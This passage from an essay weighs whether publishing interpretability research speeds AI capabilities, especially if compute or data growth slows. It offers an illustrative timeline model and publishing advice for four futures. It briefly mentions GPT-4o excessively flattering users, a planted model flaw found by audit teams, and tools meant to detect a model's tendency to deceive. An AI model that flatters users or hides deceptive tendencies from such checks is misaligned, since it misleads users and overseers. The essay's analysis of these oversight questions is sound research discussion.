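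A slowdown matters most for Chan's condition that an advance should last as models scale up. He was judging ideas when training compute grew four- or fivefold a year, so a trick that helped only models of one size was soon obsolete. If training runs stayed about the same size for several years, the trick would stay useful for that long. The historical record therefore understates what interpretability would contribute in a slowdown, though perhaps not by much. Slower scaling wouldn't have fixed H3's trouble with recalling exact details, for example.

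### Potts on general improvements

Potts rejects a different part of the reply, the assumption that improvements from interpretability have to be highly customised. His example is how transformers represent word order. Attention alone does not account for order, so early designers labelled each token with its position in the text, such as 512th. A model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens was not trained on a label for the 2,049th, and it handled longer texts badly. Newer schemes represent the distance between two tokens instead, so whatever a model learns about neighbouring words applies anywhere in a text.

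According to Potts, researchers found these schemes by studying transformers and what the models had learned, and simply scaling up the old labels would not have produced today's models that read very long texts. The improvement required no assumptions about how language works.

The gain in this example would still be available in a slowdown. The newer way of handling word order helped even the tiny models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, so a developer with little compute could have benefited from it immediately.

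The weak point is how much credit interpretability deserves. Potts says that it guided this research "in a broad sense", and he counts informal, ad hoc analysis by network designers as interpretability. By that definition, understanding has contributed a great deal to capabilities, and the question is mainly about how network designers work. The contribution is much smaller if interpretability means only research into the mechanisms inside trained models. This narrower definition is the relevant one for a safety researcher deciding whether to publish, since network designers will analyze their networks anyway.

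Potts also wants interpretability researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to better models, and to produce more concrete improvements. That would mean more spillover from interpretability into capabilities. Developers who could no longer rely on larger training runs would have a strong reason to fund this work.

### Whether the bitter-lesson reply survives

Sutton's argument assumes that large amounts of new compute will soon arrive, so slower growth weakens it. In 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and others also suggested that tinkering with network designs would become harder to afford as models grew. Developers would then look for new sources of ideas, and interpretability was an obvious one. A chip shortage would have the same effect sooner.

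According to a comment in the H3 discussion, if a developer already has several easy ways to improve a model, one more may be worth nothing, but if all the known ways are hard, one that works may be worth a great deal. Buying more compute has been the easy way. Without it, developers would value every remaining method more, including those that come from studying models.

But a greater need for insights doesn't produce them. If algorithmic progress slowed along with compute, understanding models would have to supply a much larger share of algorithmic gains just to contribute as much as before. Three things make that difficult.

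Black-box methods would still compete with interpretability, because text classifiers would stay affordable in a chip shortage and AI agents are getting better at automated search.

Some discoveries, including some in interpretability, also need large models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts. He also pointed out that academics can do many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources. A developer short of chips would probably continue that work and cut back on mapping its largest models, even though the mapping is likely to produce the findings most useful for building the next one.

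A slowdown may end, and interpretability insights that help only in large training runs would then start to improve capabilities. Anyone measuring capability gains during the slowdown would miss this effect and might conclude that publishing the insights was safe. The risk of this mistake is greatest with a deliberate pause, because developers can keep building data centres while they wait.

So the reply is much weaker as a claim about share than about absolute contribution. It is weakest for findings that reduce the cost of running a model, such as the work on outliers and low-precision arithmetic.

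### More time for safety research

A slowdown would also change the benefits of interpretability. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of AI models. Before AI becomes extremely powerful, he wants researchers to develop something like an MRI scan for AI that reliably finds problems such as a tendency to deceive. In 2025 he would have bet strongly on reaching this within 5 to 10 years, but he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and on those dates the powerful AI would come first.

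A simple calculation shows how a slowdown affects the race. Suppose AI would reach some dangerous level in four years at present growth rates, with compute growing fourfold and algorithms improving threefold each year. Suppose understanding again supplies 5% of algorithmic gains, all through published research. Suppose also that a reliable scan is equally likely to arrive any time between 5 and 10 years from now, and that publishing everything shortens the wait by 10% because researchers learn from each other.

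| | Compute grows 4× a year | Compute grows 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the dangerous level, research kept private | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Years until the dangerous level, research published | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Time lost to spillover | 1 month | 3 months |
| Chance the scan is ready in time, research kept private | 0% | 37% |
| Chance the scan is ready in time, research published | 0% | 47% |

Understanding adds 5.6% to effective compute each year in both columns, but spillover brings the danger forward by three times as many months in the slowdown, because ordinary progress is slower and the gains have more years to build up. The yearly contribution alone therefore doesn't determine how much understanding affects timing. However, the slowdown itself delays the danger by about two and a half years, which gives interpretability research a realistic chance of finishing in time when it would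 otherwise have almost none. Publishing then raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, even though it brings the danger closer.

The inputs are invented, but the pattern is more general. In this model, publishing helps if it shortens the wait for good interpretability by a larger percentage than it shortens the wait for dangerous AI. The second percentage equals understanding's share of capability gains, which is 2.2% in the first column and 3.7% in the second. A slowdown therefore means publishing must speed up interpretability slightly more to be worthwhile, but it also makes achieving that speedup much more valuable. Publishing matters most when good interpretability and dangerous AI would arrive at about the same time. If algorithms slowed as much as compute, the dangerous level would be about 12 years away, the scan would be ready in time whether or not the research was published,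 and secrecy would gain nothing.

A slowdown has another advantage for safety. In the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post, James Payor complained that when better understanding gives people some slack, developers use it up by building a larger or more complicated network that nobody understands. If networks changed more slowly, researchers would have longer to study each one before its replacement arrived.

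Neural networks pack many concepts into the same neurons, which makes them hard to read. One participant in the H3 discussion thought that solving this problem, called superposition, would help safety in the short term but do more harm than good if advanced AI was still far away. He reasoned that more people work on capabilities than on safety, and capabilities are easier to improve, so the extra years would mostly benefit people using the solution to build stronger models. Amodei, by contrast, thinks more time helps. They disagree partly about whether insights last. Safety keeps its gains over a long delay if what researchers learn about today's networks still applies to the dangerous ones. But if networks change completely, that understanding goes out of date, while the capability gains it produced carry over into later models.

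There is also some doubt about whether interpretability researchers would use the time well. Potts says he still can't point to a success story in safety. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals gave a warning. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, attempts to use one family of interpretability tools for practical work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods, although the field has recently become exciting again. Amodei gives a more encouraging example, in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams had to find it. Some of the teams that succeeded made productive use of interpretability tools.

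The time could also come from a political choice. Amodei argues that restricting chip exports could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability before building extremely powerful AI. Publishing interpretability research openly could speed up that work, but it could also shorten the lead, because Chinese companies have been among the most visible users of such findings, and anything that gets more capability out of scarce chips is most useful to whoever has the fewest.

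### What to publish in four different futures

Several people have argued that interpretability gives safety an inherent advantage. *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, which borrows ideas from biosecurity, argues that the right tools, used correctly, improve safety much more than capabilities, though not all tools do. *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research* argues that the balance will change over time and differ between projects. It would depend partly on which inputs, such as compute or data, are scarce.

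| What happens | Understanding's share of gains | Its absolute contribution | What a cautious researcher would publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and data keep growing | Stays small | Small, with scale-dependent insights growing in value | Nearly everything; show trusted colleagues first if a finding clearly improves large training runs |
| Only compute slows | Rises, most of all in the first year or two | Probably flat or lower, but higher for findings that make models cheaper to run | Safety tools and most analysis; hold back efficiency gains with little safety value |
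| Only data runs short | Rises slightly or stays the same | Perhaps a little higher, through choosing which data to repeat or create | Nearly everything, except methods for finding the data that teaches dangerous skills |
| Both slow | Rises the most | Uncertain; higher only if understanding replaces experiments or gets more out of scarce text | Safety tools; review general findings one by one, including those that would pay off when scaling resumes |

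Most of the 2023 arguments assumed the first case, and the reply to the spillover worry is strongest there. An insight worth two months of scaling matters little compared with the benefits of a growing research field. There is still some case for secrecy, because Chan's point about a single lasting advance applies fully when compute is growing. The gain from a better architecture would increase with every larger training run.

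If only compute slows, the reply is much weaker for a narrow group of findings, including ways to run models at lower precision, skip unnecessary computation, and predict which experiments will fail. Developers who are short of chips can use these findings without waiting for larger runs. The effect on other findings is smaller, even though interpretability's share of progress would rise.

A shortage of data alone changes the case for interpretability research the least. Developers would have plenty of compute for synthetic data, reinforcement learning and black-box search, so understanding a model would help mainly by showing what it still needs to learn. Matlin and colleagues warn that someone could use such knowledge to concentrate harmful skills. That risk would matter more if developers had to create their own data and wanted to know what to put in it.

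The last case is the least predictable. Developers would lose both of the easy ways to improve a model, so they would have the strongest motive to study networks closely. But they would also have the fewest experiments to test their findings, and economists don't yet know how far understanding could replace experiments.

Following the publishing advice requires a way to tell one kind of finding from another. In Hobbhahn and Chan's collection of views, Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, suggests asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He thinks that trying to track indirect effects would paralyse the field, and that new researchers worry far too much, since their first projects are very unlikely to advance capabilities. His test would still work well in a slowdown. It would flag efficiency tricks,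 which gain the most value when chips are scarce, but not work on how models represent ideas. However, it would also miss a general insight that becomes useful only years later in larger models.

Stephen Casper, another contributor, would be cautious earlier and often avoid research that is too risky to publish. He also points out that many methods that make networks easier to interpret also make them perform worse. Publishing these methods carries little risk in any of the four cases, although a developer short of compute would be less willing to use them.

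Keeping interpretability research secret would do more harm during a slowdown. The forum writer 1a3orn argues that interpretability is largely a matter of building useful tools, and that tools improve through thousands of small changes by the people who use them. He would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner within five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. That is a large speedup. Understanding would have to supply about 9% of all capability gains to produce it, four times the share in the calculation for present growth. But a long slowdown would give such tools time to mature, and keeping them private would waste much of that time.

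Withholding a paper also doesn't prevent spillover inside an AI company. Many interpretability researchers work for developers, and people who follow the field disagree about how much pressure those researchers are under to produce commercially useful results. Some think the pressure is substantial, while others think the teams choose their own directions almost completely. If larger training runs stopped delivering gains, managers would have a new reason to ask their interpretability teams for help. If the teams stopped publishing, competitors would learn less, but so would the outside researchers who check whether the models are safe.
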